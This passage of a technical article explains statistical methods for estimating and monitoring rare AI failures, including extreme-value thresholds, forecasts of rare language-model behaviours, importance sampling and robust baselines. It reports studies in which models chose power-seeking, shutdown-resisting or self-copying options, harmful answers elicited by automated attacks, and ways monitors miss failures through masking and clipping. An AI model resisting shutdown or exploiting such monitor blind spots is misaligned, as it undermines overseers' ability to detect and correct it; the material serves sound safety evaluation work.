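If the shape is really 0.3 and the operator assumes zero, about eight in 10,000 ordinary readings will set off an alarm instead of one. If the shape is really zero and the operator assumes 0.3, ordinary readings will almost never set off an alarm, but the monitor will also miss failures with readings between 15 and 23.

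Fitting the shape to only 200 excesses leaves it uncertain. When the true shape is 0.3, the standard large-sample formulas for a maximum-likelihood fit give a typical error of about 0.09 in the shape and 3.3 in the threshold. The fitted threshold would usually fall between about 17 and 29, provided that the generalized Pareto model is right. Estimating the threshold without a model is less precise, because the best available estimate of a one-in-10,000 level from 10,000 readings is roughly the largest reading, which would fall between about 18 and 56 in 95% of samples.

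### Where the tail begins

The operator still has to choose t. As *Beyond Static Thresholds* (Nguyen, El Malki and colleagues, 2025) explains, a higher t reduces bias, because the generalized Pareto model fits better further out in the tail, but it leaves fewer excesses to fit. *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026) compares several published methods for choosing t, including plots that show where the fitted shape parameter stabilizes, statistical tests, and Bayesian weighting.

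Many people set the threshold t so that a fixed share of readings, such as the top 5%, lies above it. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025), which concerns near-collisions on roads, calls the choice of quantile subjective and says that a constant t can bias the estimates when conditions such as traffic volume change. An AI service with busy and quiet hours, or with very different groups of users, could have the same problem.

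The choice of t may not matter much in some datasets. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026), a search for sudden brightening in distant galaxies, found that its alarm threshold stayed stable as t varied from the 90th to the 98th percentile.

Even a stable fitted shape may change further out in the tail. A log-normal distribution, for example, has a limiting shape of zero, but if its logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, a 1987 approximation by Smith gives a shape of about 0.26 at the 98th percentile. If the median is 1, extrapolating from there with a shape of 0.26 puts the one-in-10,000 level at about 45, while a shape of zero puts it at 25. The true value is 41. So a monitor usually extrapolates more accurately with the shape that fits its readings than with the theoretical limit, although the error grows as it extrapolates further.

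The fitting method also matters. Nguyen and colleagues use the *method of moments*, which calculates the shape from the mean μ and variance S² of the excesses:

ξ = ½ × (1 − μ²/S²)

This formula is simple to update, but its estimate of the shape is always below 0.5. The eBay spending data described earlier had a tail exponent between 1 and 2, which corresponds to a shape between 0.5 and 1. For readings like those, the method of moments would underestimate how heavy the tail is and set the threshold too low. Maximum likelihood can estimate shapes of 0.5 or more.

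### SPOT

SPOT (Streaming Peaks Over Threshold) turns the method into a continuous alarm. Siffer, Fouque and colleagues introduced it in 2017 in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*. It works as follows:

1. Collect an initial batch of readings and set t at a high quantile, such as the 98th percentile.
2. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over t, and calculate the alarm threshold T for the chosen probability q.
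3. If a new reading is above T, raise an alarm and leave the reading out of the data.
4. If it is between t and T, add its excess to the data, fit the distribution again and recalculate T.
5. If it is below t, add one to the count of readings and carry on.

Since t stays fixed, the basic version assumes normal behaviour is stable. A variant called DSPOT subtracts a moving average from the readings first, so that slow changes in their level don't set off alarms. Nguyen and colleagues instead use a moving window to monitor a mobile base station for attackers who flood it with connection requests and never complete them. Their system uses the last few minutes of data to recalculate a threshold for the number of requests, and the last few hours to recalculate one for the share of completed connections. It raises an alarm only if both readings are extreme.

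### Tests against simpler thresholds

Tests of peaks over threshold have to check both whether the false-alarm rate is close to the target and whether the threshold finds more failures than a simpler rule would.

Asadi's results on false alarms are mostly good. With a target false alarm rate of 1%, the actual rate on new data was between 0.96% and 1.14% on five of his seven datasets. It was 1.8% on a dataset with 36 measurements per point and 4.1% on one with 64. With a target of 0.1%, the rates on these two datasets were 0.38% and 1.2%, so the second had about 12 times as many false alarms as intended. Asadi attributes the excess to his model of normal data, which degrades when each point has many measurements. He did not test targets so low that the training data contain no examples that extreme, although extrapolation should be most useful there.

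A monitor can meet its target false-alarm rate and still miss most failures. On Asadi's mammography data, the 1% threshold met its target almost exactly but caught only 34% of the anomalies, and the 0.1% threshold caught 20%.

Hadian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *FourStat*, compared several automatic rules for setting thresholds. They trained a model that gives each point in a time series an anomaly score, then kept only the series in which some threshold would have separated the anomaly perfectly from everything else. They calculated each rule's F1 score on these series. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies found, and equals 1 for a perfect result. The table shows each rule's average score over nine kinds of anomaly.

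| Rule for the threshold | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 0.19 |
| Mean plus 3 standard deviations | 0.29 |
| Mean plus 4 standard deviations | 0.35 |
| Mean plus 5 standard deviations | 0.42 |
| High quantile of the training scores | 0.29 |
| Peaks over threshold | 0.49 |
| Extreme value model of the largest score in each block | 0.46 |

Peaks over threshold beat the quantile rule on all nine kinds of anomaly, and beat a threshold of five standard deviations on eight. But the standard-deviation rule was still improving at five, the highest value Hadian and colleagues tested, and six or seven might have matched peaks over threshold. Every rule scored far below 1, even though a perfect threshold existed for every series. Hadian and colleagues conclude that choosing a threshold remains an open problem.

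In some applications the extreme value model hardly affects the result. The galaxy search used a false-alarm probability of 1% and flagged 92 of 9,104 objects, almost exactly as many as a plain 99th percentile would have flagged. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) set t at the 98th percentile and also aimed for 1%. In their formula, k/(nq) is only 2, so changing the shape from 0 to 0.3 moves the threshold by less than a tenth of the scale. The same change moved it by 7.7 times the scale in the one-in-10,000 example.

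Alcarria and colleagues sensibly fall back on a plain quantile when there are fewer than 30 excesses. They also warn that the 1% false-positive rate is a target, not a guarantee. In their tests on two space missions, the monitor wrongly flagged about 2% of normal measurements on one and about 20% on the other. Some of the extra false positives may come from a later step that merges alarms less than six hours apart, and some from changes between the training month and the month after it.

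Nguyen and colleagues report more than 93% accuracy, precision and recall for their base-station monitor, with an average delay of 2.72 seconds before an alarm. They say the monitor clearly outperforms methods that assume a bell curve. The traffic was real, but the attacks were simulated. None of these tests used readings from a language model, so the results are better evidence about the thresholds in general than about how well the thresholds would work on a chatbot or coding agent.

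### Does SPOT trim its own tail?

SPOT excludes from its data any reading that raises an alarm. A critic can fairly call this trimming, because a method meant to measure the tail discards the most extreme readings before estimating how heavy the tail is. Some of those readings are false alarms, which belong to normal behaviour.

The effect can be large. Suppose nothing ever goes wrong, and the excesses over t = 10 have a scale of 1 and a shape of 0.3, as in the earlier example. The correct threshold is 23.0. If the monitor discards everything above 23.0 and fits the remaining excesses by the method of moments, the new threshold is about 19.7, even with unlimited data. Discarding everything above 19.7 lowers the threshold again, and it eventually settles near 17, where normal readings set off about four alarms in 10,000 instead of one. SPOT would drift more slowly because it keeps its initial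 batch, which no alarm has filtered, whereas a moving window eventually contains only filtered readings. The threshold should also drift less with maximum likelihood, which depends less on the few largest excesses.

Defenders of SPOT can reply that keeping the readings that raise alarms would be worse. Suppose an attack adds 20 readings of 100 to the same 10,000, and the monitor keeps them. The method of moments then gives a threshold of about 125, so a second attack just like the first would raise no alarm, which is another case of masking. Unlike ordinary trimming, SPOT also raises an alarm before it drops a reading, so a person can look at it.

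The reply is persuasive about attacks and faults, but not about lasting changes in normal behaviour. If a new version of a model doubles the length of every answer, most readings may exceed the old threshold. The monitor would exclude those readings, and the threshold would never adjust. Alcarria and colleagues avoid this by retraining every month, but they filter out extreme readings first and move the threshold only 5% of the way to its new estimate each time. After a permanent doubling, the threshold would take about 14 months to get halfway to its new level.

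A better compromise is for the operator to return an alarmed reading to the data only if a reviewer finds that it was normal. This would remove most of the downward drift without letting an attack raise the threshold, but it requires someone to review every alarm and usually be right. Where that is impractical, the operator can fit a version of the generalized Pareto distribution that accounts for the missing readings above T.

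## The case for estimating failures before they are seen

Peaks over threshold can extrapolate from extreme readings to unseen failures, but only if the readings rise as the system gets closer to failure. A safety test often provides no such readings. If a chatbot gives out dangerous information once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests with one answer each has a 99% chance of finding nothing.

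Researchers have developed two ways to estimate the rate anyway. Extrapolation measures how close each test request came to causing a failure, then extends the pattern to more requests. Importance sampling draws answers from an altered system that fails often, then corrects for the alteration.

Many developers also search for inputs that make a system fail. But finding a failure doesn't tell them how often it happens. The search may turn up an input that no user would ever write, or miss an ordinary one that causes failures every week. Operators need to know the frequency of failures to decide whether to release a system, or how many people should review its work.

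### Elicitation probabilities

A safe answer looks the same however likely the model was to fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query by estimating its *elicitation probability*, the probability that an answer sampled from the model shows a given behaviour. Two queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a million will almost certainly both pass a single test, although the first is a thousand times as likely to cause a failure.

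If the behaviour is a fixed sentence, the tester can calculate the elicitation probability from the model's word probabilities in one pass, without generating any text. This takes little compute, but it ignores every other way of wording the same information. If the behaviour can take many forms, the tester has to sample many answers to the same query and count the failures.

Jones and colleagues forecast three kinds of risk for a deployment with n queries:

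- *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries.
- *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5.
- *Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is tiny and no query exceeds the threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%. If one query has an elicitation probability of 0.9 and the rest have zero, both risks are 90%. A developer could fix the single bad query, but no single fix would remove a small risk spread over every query.

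### The Gumbel-tail forecast

All three risks depend mainly on the highest elicitation probabilities, and a large deployment will contain higher ones than a small test. The forecast works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Pair each with the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, this is log(1/1,000) for the highest score and log(2/1,000) for the next.
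3. Fit a straight line, log(share) = a × score + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−score)).

(Jones and colleagues print the formula in step 4 with the sign of b reversed, but it follows from their previous line as given here.)

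The double logarithm maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so the forecast can never exceed 1. It also means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies log p by a constant factor less than 1.

For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest elicitation probability will be about 0.002 among 10,000 queries, 0.017 among 100,000 and 0.065 among a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 such queries would very probably find nothing.

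Using a straight line means assuming that the scores have an exponential tail, which is the generalized Pareto distribution with a shape of zero. Extreme value theory allows two other kinds of tail. Jones and colleagues chose this one, which is associated with the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with training language models, where the logarithm of the model's average error tends to fall along a straight line as computing power increases. Like training, trying more queries is a kind of search, so its best result might improve in a similar way. The analogy is loose, and the case for the line rests mainly on how well it forecasts.

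### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues then measured how likely four models (two versions of Claude and their untuned base models) were to reply with a specific sentence containing a key fact. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which is the same as assuming that −log p is log-normal.

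The Gumbel-tail forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. Although 72% of them were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average to bring the overall average to 1.7. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. With 1,000 test queries instead of 100, the average miss of the Gumbel-tail forecasts fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude to 1.3, while the log-normal fit barely improved.

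The paper's introduction gives a higher figure of 86% within one order of magnitude, but only for forecasts of the risk among 90,000 queries made from 900 queries. The 72% covers every combination of sizes in the main experiment. The 86% is also based on fewer forecasts, because only one split of that size fits into 100,000 queries.

Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The Gumbel-tail forecast was too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal fit 72%. The Gumbel-tail method forecasts the level that one query in n exceeds on average. The highest of n queries exceeds that level 63% of the time, so even a perfect fit would be too low more often than the 50% that Jones and colleagues expect of an unbiased method. The observed 34% therefore indicates a clear tendency to overestimate, which is safer, although later tests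 found conditions in which the method underestimates.

The advantage over the log-normal fit was larger for behaviour frequency. The table shows the average error in orders of magnitude, first for the dangerous topics and then for a second experiment on misaligned actions.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous topics | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous topics | 0.8 | 3.7 |
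| Aggregate risk, dangerous topics (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A fit that puts the tail slightly too low can greatly underestimate how many queries lie beyond a high threshold, which explains the log-normal fit's errors of about four orders of magnitude.

The misaligned-actions experiment used about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that define a model's role. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, resist shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The errors for worst-query risk were small partly because the probabilities were already high. When no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, the average error rose to 0.19, against 0.28 for the log-normal fit.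 Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what a model would do in open-ended work.

The probability of one exact sentence is an even more artificial measure, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on sampled answers. They drew 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries on a topic and counted those with a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The forecast of the worst-query risk was off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 0.47 for the assumption that deployment would be no worse than the test. When the highest elicitation probability rose from below 0.5 in the test to above 0.5 at deployment, the forecast was also above 0.5 three times out of four.

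The forecasts were less useful for choosing which of two models to use to write hostile queries. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common winner. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two results differed by more than a factor of 100.

### What extrapolation takes for granted

Jones and colleagues drew test and deployment queries from the same source. In practice, users change their habits and attackers adapt to the model's defences, so a forecast from last month's queries may not hold. The forecast also depends on just ten scores and has no margin of error. The tested deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the tests, but a developer with 1,000 test queries and a billion real ones would need a forecast for a deployment a million times as large as the test.

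Failures that have a separate cause are a deeper problem. Suppose a fault affects one query in 50,000 and has no effect on the others. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, and if it does, the ten highest scores will show no sign of the fault. The line can forecast failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next, but not a fault that appears only on inputs unlike any in the test.

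Extrapolation is defensible because the alternative is often to report zero failures and treat the system as safe. A forecast that is typically off by a factor of 10 to 100 is better than that if the decision depends on whether a failure will happen once a century or once a day.

### Reweighting answers from a failure-prone model

Extrapolation requires elicitation probabilities, and measuring small ones by repeated sampling takes many samples. With 100 answers to a query, a tester can't distinguish a probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. Measuring a probability of one in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% would take about a million answers.

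Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a *proposal*, a different model that fails more often. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model gives answer x, q(x) the probability that the proposal gives it, and h(x) equal 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the real failure probability unchanged:

failure probability = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

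The last sum is an average over answers from the proposal. So the tester draws N answers from the proposal, gives each failure a weight of p(x)/q(x) and each safe answer a weight of zero, and averages the weights. If the real model gives some harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the proposal gives it half the time, that answer has a weight of 0.0002.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions is exactly the real failure probability. This is true for any proposal that can produce every failing answer the real model can. If the proposal can't produce some of those answers, the estimate leaves them out and is too low on average.

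Unbiased estimates can still be useless if they vary too much. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's answers that fail, the squared relative error is on average

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D, the chi-square divergence, measures how much the proposal's mixture of failures differs from the real model's. It is zero when the proposal makes every kind of failure more common by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and D = 0, 100 answers give a typical error of 10%. For a failure probability of one in 10,000, ordinary sampling would need a million answers to reach the same error.

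The variance becomes very large when the proposal rarely produces a kind of failure that matters. Suppose the real model fails once in 10,000 answers, and half of these failures are type A and half are type B. The proposal produces a type A failure on half its answers, but a type B failure on only one in a million. Type A failures then have a weight of 0.0001, and type B failures have a weight of 50.

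In a run of 500 answers, the tester will almost certainly see only type A failures and estimate a failure probability of 0.00005, half the true value. The observed weights will all be equal, so nothing will look wrong. About one run in 2,000 will include a type B failure, and its estimate will be about 0.1, a thousand times the true value. The estimate is correct on average, but reducing its error to 10% would take about 25 million answers, 25 times as many as ordinary sampling needs.

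The weights in this example are heavy-tailed, so the tester faces the same choice as an operator with heavy-tailed delays. Clipping the weights would remove the extreme estimates, but the result would always be about half the true value.

Language models are especially prone to unstable weights because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. If each of 500 ratios is 1% too high, the product is about 145 times its correct value.

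### Tests on harmful answers

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to five safety-trained, open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. The queries were 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without the tricks attackers use to get around a model's safeguards. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

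The proposal was a version of the tested model, modified to give harmful answers more readily. A stronger modification produces more failures but makes the answers less like the real model's, so it raises r and may also raise D. Angell and colleagues blended the modified version with the original to limit the mismatch, and used a tenth of the queries to choose the settings. These settings gave the smallest error on every model in their comparison.

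They report that importance sampling matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary answers to such a query have a 95% chance of containing no failure. The method also worked on harmless questions designed to elicit flattery or made-up facts. On these questions, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two.

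The brute-force results came from 10,000 answers per query. If a query's true failure probability is 0.0001, there is a 37% chance that none of those answers is a failure, and Angell and colleagues left queries with no observed failures out of the comparison. There is essentially nothing to check estimates below 0.0001 against. One of their estimates is 5 × 10⁻¹², or one in 200 billion, and figures that low are untested.

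When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can also outnumber them. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimated failure probability will be about 11 times too high, however many answers the tester draws. A judge that overlooks harmful answers would make the estimate too low. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harm that judges don't detect.

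### From measured queries to unseen ones

An accurate probability for one query says little about similar queries. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to defeat the safeguards. The rewrites could change the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. (The lower figure is too small for ordinary sampling to confirm, but a check with 200 ordinary answers per query broadly agreed with the estimates for the riskiest rewrites.)

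They therefore used the estimates to forecast the risk from queries they had not measured. If F is the share of measured queries with an elicitation probability at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

For example, if one measured query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the chance that at least one of 500 new queries will exceed it is 39%. Angell and colleagues put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in the measured group and found that the formula gave reliable forecasts for the other 70%.

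This was an easier test than forecasting a deployment because most requests had rewrites in both groups, so the new queries were largely variations on ones already measured. The formula also uses only the observed distribution, so if no measured query exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of new queries.

The Gumbel-tail method avoids that problem by extending the tail, but its main experiments relied on the probability of one exact sentence. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure the elicitation probabilities and an extreme value model to extend them, but they did not test this combination.

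### Building the proposal in steps

An altered model is hard to build if nobody has seen the failure. Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues' method uses examples of the failure to build and tune the altered model, and that finding those examples may take an enormous number of samples. Their own method, published in September 2026, doesn't need examples of the failure.

The method starts with a copy of the model under test and trains it in rounds. In each round, the copy generates a batch of answers, and training rewards a smooth signal related to the failure while penalizing the copy for departing from the original model. The penalty automatically grows when the weights on the answers become too uneven and shrinks when they are more even than necessary. After the last round, the tester draws fresh answers from the copy and reweights them in the usual way.

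The signal only has to guide the search, because a separate yes-or-no rule decides what counts as a failure. An operator might define failure as an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data. A signal that rewards any attempt to delete data would also produce many harmless attempts, which waste samples but don't bias the estimate. A signal that fails to reward one route to the failure is much worse, because the trained copy may almost never take that route.

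Yang and colleagues tested the method on more than 300 events, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their main set of tests, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training. On the smaller of two models, with 128 answers per estimate, the 95th-percentile error across repeated runs averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude. An estimate for an event with a probability of one in 100 million would usually fall between about one in 1.6 billion and one in 6 million.

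They could check such small probabilities because most of the events were very simple, typically a chosen token appearing somewhere in an answer of up to 50 tokens. A tester can compute this probability without waiting for the token to appear, by adding up the probability that it comes next at each step until it first occurs. Every ordinary answer then gives a little information about even the rarest token.

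No comparable shortcut exists for an event like "the answer helps someone commit fraud". The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. So the results are strong evidence that importance sampling can estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion when the signal is good, but only weak evidence that anyone can find a good signal for a complicated failure.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

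*Multilevel splitting* doesn't need a proposal or weights. It divides the route to a failure into stages, each fairly likely once the system has reached the one before, and multiplies their probabilities. Five stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 0.00001. One common version works like this:

1. Draw a large sample and score each case by how close it is to failure.
2. Keep the top 10% of cases and record the lowest score among them as a threshold.
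3. Make small random changes to the surviving cases, accepting only those that stay above the threshold, until there is a full sample again.
4. Repeat until the threshold reaches the failure level. Multiply 0.1 for each completed stage by the share of the final sample that fails.

With 20,000 cases per stage, estimating a probability of 0.00001 takes about 100,000 cases. Ordinary sampling would need about 10 million to estimate it with a 10% error.

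The score is hard to define for an AI system. An engineer can use the load on a beam, but a chatbot has no obvious measure of how close it is to giving harmful advice. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning one from labelled examples. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, and the score measures how far the case lies towards the region where known failures cluster.

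They first tried this on a classifier that reads handwritten digits, making random changes to the images. The true failure rate averaged about 0.40%. A traditional version of splitting estimated 0.96%, while the version with learned scores came within about 0.001 percentage points of the true rate, an average error roughly 400 to 500 times smaller. These failures were common enough to check the estimates with ordinary sampling, so the experiment didn't test the method on very rare failures.

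The language-model experiment was an easier test than it looks. Wang and colleagues collected attempts by an automated attacker to get past the safeguards of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, and found success rates of 5% to 25%. They made the failures rare by assuming that only a small share of users, such as one in 1,000, are attackers, and multiplying the success rate by that share. The best score gave estimates within 2.6% of the reference values on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the estimates may have been more than 2.6% from the true values.

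The method also needs examples of the failures it measures. The score identifies a region near the known failures, and a correction based on labelled data converts the probability of reaching that region into the probability of a real failure. When Wang and colleagues switched to a different style of attack and kept the old correction, the error was about 42%. Recalculating the correction with labelled examples of the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%. An operator facing a new kind of attack would not have those examples.

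Splitting avoids unstable weights, but its score has to rank cases that haven't failed yet, and small changes to the surviving cases have to lead towards every important kind of failure. Yang and colleagues compared their method with one that, like splitting, makes small changes to text guided by a score. The other method found no failures for events rarer than about one in 100,000. Iterative proposals can use a cruder signal than splitting, but they require retraining the model, which splitting doesn't.

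### High estimates and low ones

Wang and colleagues prove, under an assumption about the probability of each stage, that with 95% confidence their estimate is at most 20 times the true probability of the region that the score identifies. An estimate of one in 1,000 would therefore be good evidence that the true probability is at least one in 20,000. The guarantee does not limit underestimates, so an estimate of one in a billion would not rule out a true probability of one in 1,000.

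At a single stage, any unbiased estimate that can't be negative, including one from importance sampling, has similar protection against large overestimates. By Markov's inequality, it can exceed 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time. No similar bound limits underestimates. In the earlier example with failures of types A and B, nearly every run gave an estimate that was too low but looked precise.

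Yang and colleagues also note that the observed weights in their own method can't show whether the proposal has missed a route to failure. High estimates from these methods are therefore more trustworthy than low ones. A developer can use a high estimate to delay a release, but should want independent evidence, such as a second proposal built differently, before relying on a low one.

### From a test to a monitor

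Most of this work concerns tests before release, but an operator could use the same calculations afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries to measure how close a model is to some unwanted behaviour. They also suggest refitting the line as queries arrive to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Using real queries would reduce the mismatch between the test set and what users ask.

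Measuring 1,000 queries a day with 500 answers each means generating 500,000 extra answers a day, half as many as a service with a million daily requests produces for its users. Jones and colleagues note that the tester could stop early on queries that are unlikely to be among the ten highest, which would save most of the work if a few answers are enough to rule out most queries.

Importance sampling requires being able to modify the model, or at least to obtain its exact word probabilities and a suitable proposal distribution. Usually only the developer can do this, so a company that rents a model through an online service would have to rely on repeated sampling.

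Agents' failures are even harder to estimate, because they may depend on a long series of actions and on how users and other software respond. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their estimate to conversations with a simulated user, but they tested only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. For an agent that edits files or sends payments, the operator would also need a safe copy of its working environment in which to repeat each task hundreds of times.

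## Does clipping hide failures or expose them?

Clipping can hide failures or expose them, depending on what the operator clips. An operator can clip the input before the model receives it, the past readings that set the baseline, the score that the monitor compares with its alarm threshold, or the readings that go into a reported average. Clipping the baseline readings usually makes failures easier to find, but clipping the score can make them impossible to find.

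### Clipping the input

Clipping an input changes what the system does as well as what the monitor records. Suppose a bank caps payment amounts at $10,000 before passing them to its fraud model. The model then receives the same amount for a $2 million payment as for a $10,000 one, and it may approve a transfer that it would otherwise have blocked. A monitor that reads the capped amount will record nothing unusual. But the cap could also prevent failures if the model behaves erratically on amounts far larger than those in its training data.

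For a language model, the nearest equivalent of clipping is truncating long prompts to a maximum length. Cutting the start of a long conversation may remove an instruction never to delete files. If the agent later deletes files, the monitor will record a failure on a prompt of permitted length, with no sign of the missing instruction.

An operator who clips inputs before they reach the model can still record the original values. Comparing the failure rate on clipped inputs with the rate on inputs just below the cap would give some idea of whether clipping helps.

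### Masking in the baseline

Two failures can mask each other when a monitor includes them in its baseline. Suppose the baseline is calculated from 20 readings. Eighteen lie near 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and two are failures with a reading of 100. The mean is 19 and the standard deviation is about 27, so both failures are just under three standard deviations above the mean, and an alarm set at three standard deviations misses them. If only one of the 20 readings were a failure, it would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean and would set off the alarm.

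Larger failures would be no easier to catch. Suppose a share e of the readings lies at a distance D above all the others, and D is so large that the spread of the ordinary readings hardly matters. The mean is then eD above the ordinary readings, which puts the failures (1 − e)D above the mean. The standard deviation is D√(e(1 − e)). Dividing one by the other gives each failure's score:

score = √((1 − e)/e)

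D cancels out. The score is about 4.4 when 5% of the readings are failures and exactly 3 when 10% are. The earlier list of ten delays had one outlier, which is also 10%, so no delay could have been more than three standard deviations above the mean, however long it was.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives an example in which a length is measured five times and one result is recorded as 63.1 instead of 6.31. The error has a z-score of only 1.79, so a typical cut-off of 2.5 misses it. No reading in a sample of five can score higher than this when the standard deviation is calculated with the usual sample formula.

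The usual remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the median distance of the readings from their median. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.4826, which makes it equal to the standard deviation for a bell curve. This raises the error's score from 1.79 to 1,277.5 in Rousseeuw and Hubert's example. In the example with 20 readings, the median is still about 10 and the spread about 1, so both failures are about 90 spreads from the median.

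Many people still use the older rule, which treats values more than three standard deviations from the mean as outliers. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) quotes a 2013 paper by Leys and colleagues, who found that researchers commonly used this rule.

The MAD is harder to distort than the standard deviation, but outliers still bias it upwards. For this reason, *Robust normality transformation and outlier detection in diverse distributions* (2025), a paper on brain-imaging data, warns against relying too heavily on scores based on the median and MAD. If the ordinary readings follow a bell curve and a tenth of all readings are distant outliers on one side, the MAD rises by about 14%. That would reduce 90 spreads to just under 80, which makes no practical difference here, but the same proportional reduction could hide a failure close to the threshold.

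### The same cap in two places

Clipping the baseline data also removes most of the masking. With a cap of 15, the two failures in the baseline count as 15, so the mean falls to 10.5 and the standard deviation to about 1.8. An unclipped reading of 100 is then about 50 standard deviations above the mean. But if the monitor also clips the reading it is testing, the 100 becomes 15, which is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean and too low to set off the alarm.

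Winsorising can fail in the baseline too. If the operator winsorises the top 5% of the 20 readings, the highest reading takes the value of the next highest, which is also 100. The readings therefore stay the same, and the monitor misses both failures.

A good rule is therefore to limit how much extreme readings affect the baseline, but to compare every reading with it unclipped. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe the *minimum covariance determinant* method, which does this when each case has several measurements. It looks for the most compact group containing a set share of the cases, such as three quarters. It calculates the centre and spread from that group alone, then measures how far every case lies from the centre, including those outside the group.

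Rousseeuw and Hubert compare an ordinary baseline with a robust one on the body and brain weights of 28 animal species. Three dinosaurs, with heavy bodies and small brains, stretch the ordinary baseline so much that they fall near the edge of its normal range. The robust baseline clearly separates them from the other species. The dinosaurs aren't errors, and Rousseeuw and Hubert advise investigating outliers rather than simply deleting them.

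### Tests of robust baselines

Hochenbaum, Vallis and Kejariwal (2017), in *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning*, compared an ordinary baseline (mean and standard deviation) with a robust one (median and MAD) on production data from Twitter, such as processor use and tweets per minute. After removing regular daily patterns, they applied a test with each baseline that sets aside the most extreme reading, recalculates the baseline from the rest and repeats this up to a fixed number of times.

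Setting readings aside already reduces masking. In the example with 20 readings, setting one failure aside raises the other failure's score to 4.2. The ordinary version was therefore a stronger baseline than a plain three-standard-deviation rule.

The table shows the averages for three kinds of test. Recall is the share of anomalies found, and precision is the share of alarms that were correct.

| What counted as an anomaly | Recall, ordinary | Recall, robust | Precision, ordinary | Precision, robust |
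|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings above a capacity limit | 47.5% | 77% | 75% | 59% |
| Changes in user behaviour | 31.5% | 65% | 100% | 95% |
| Artificial anomalies added to smoothed data | 96% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

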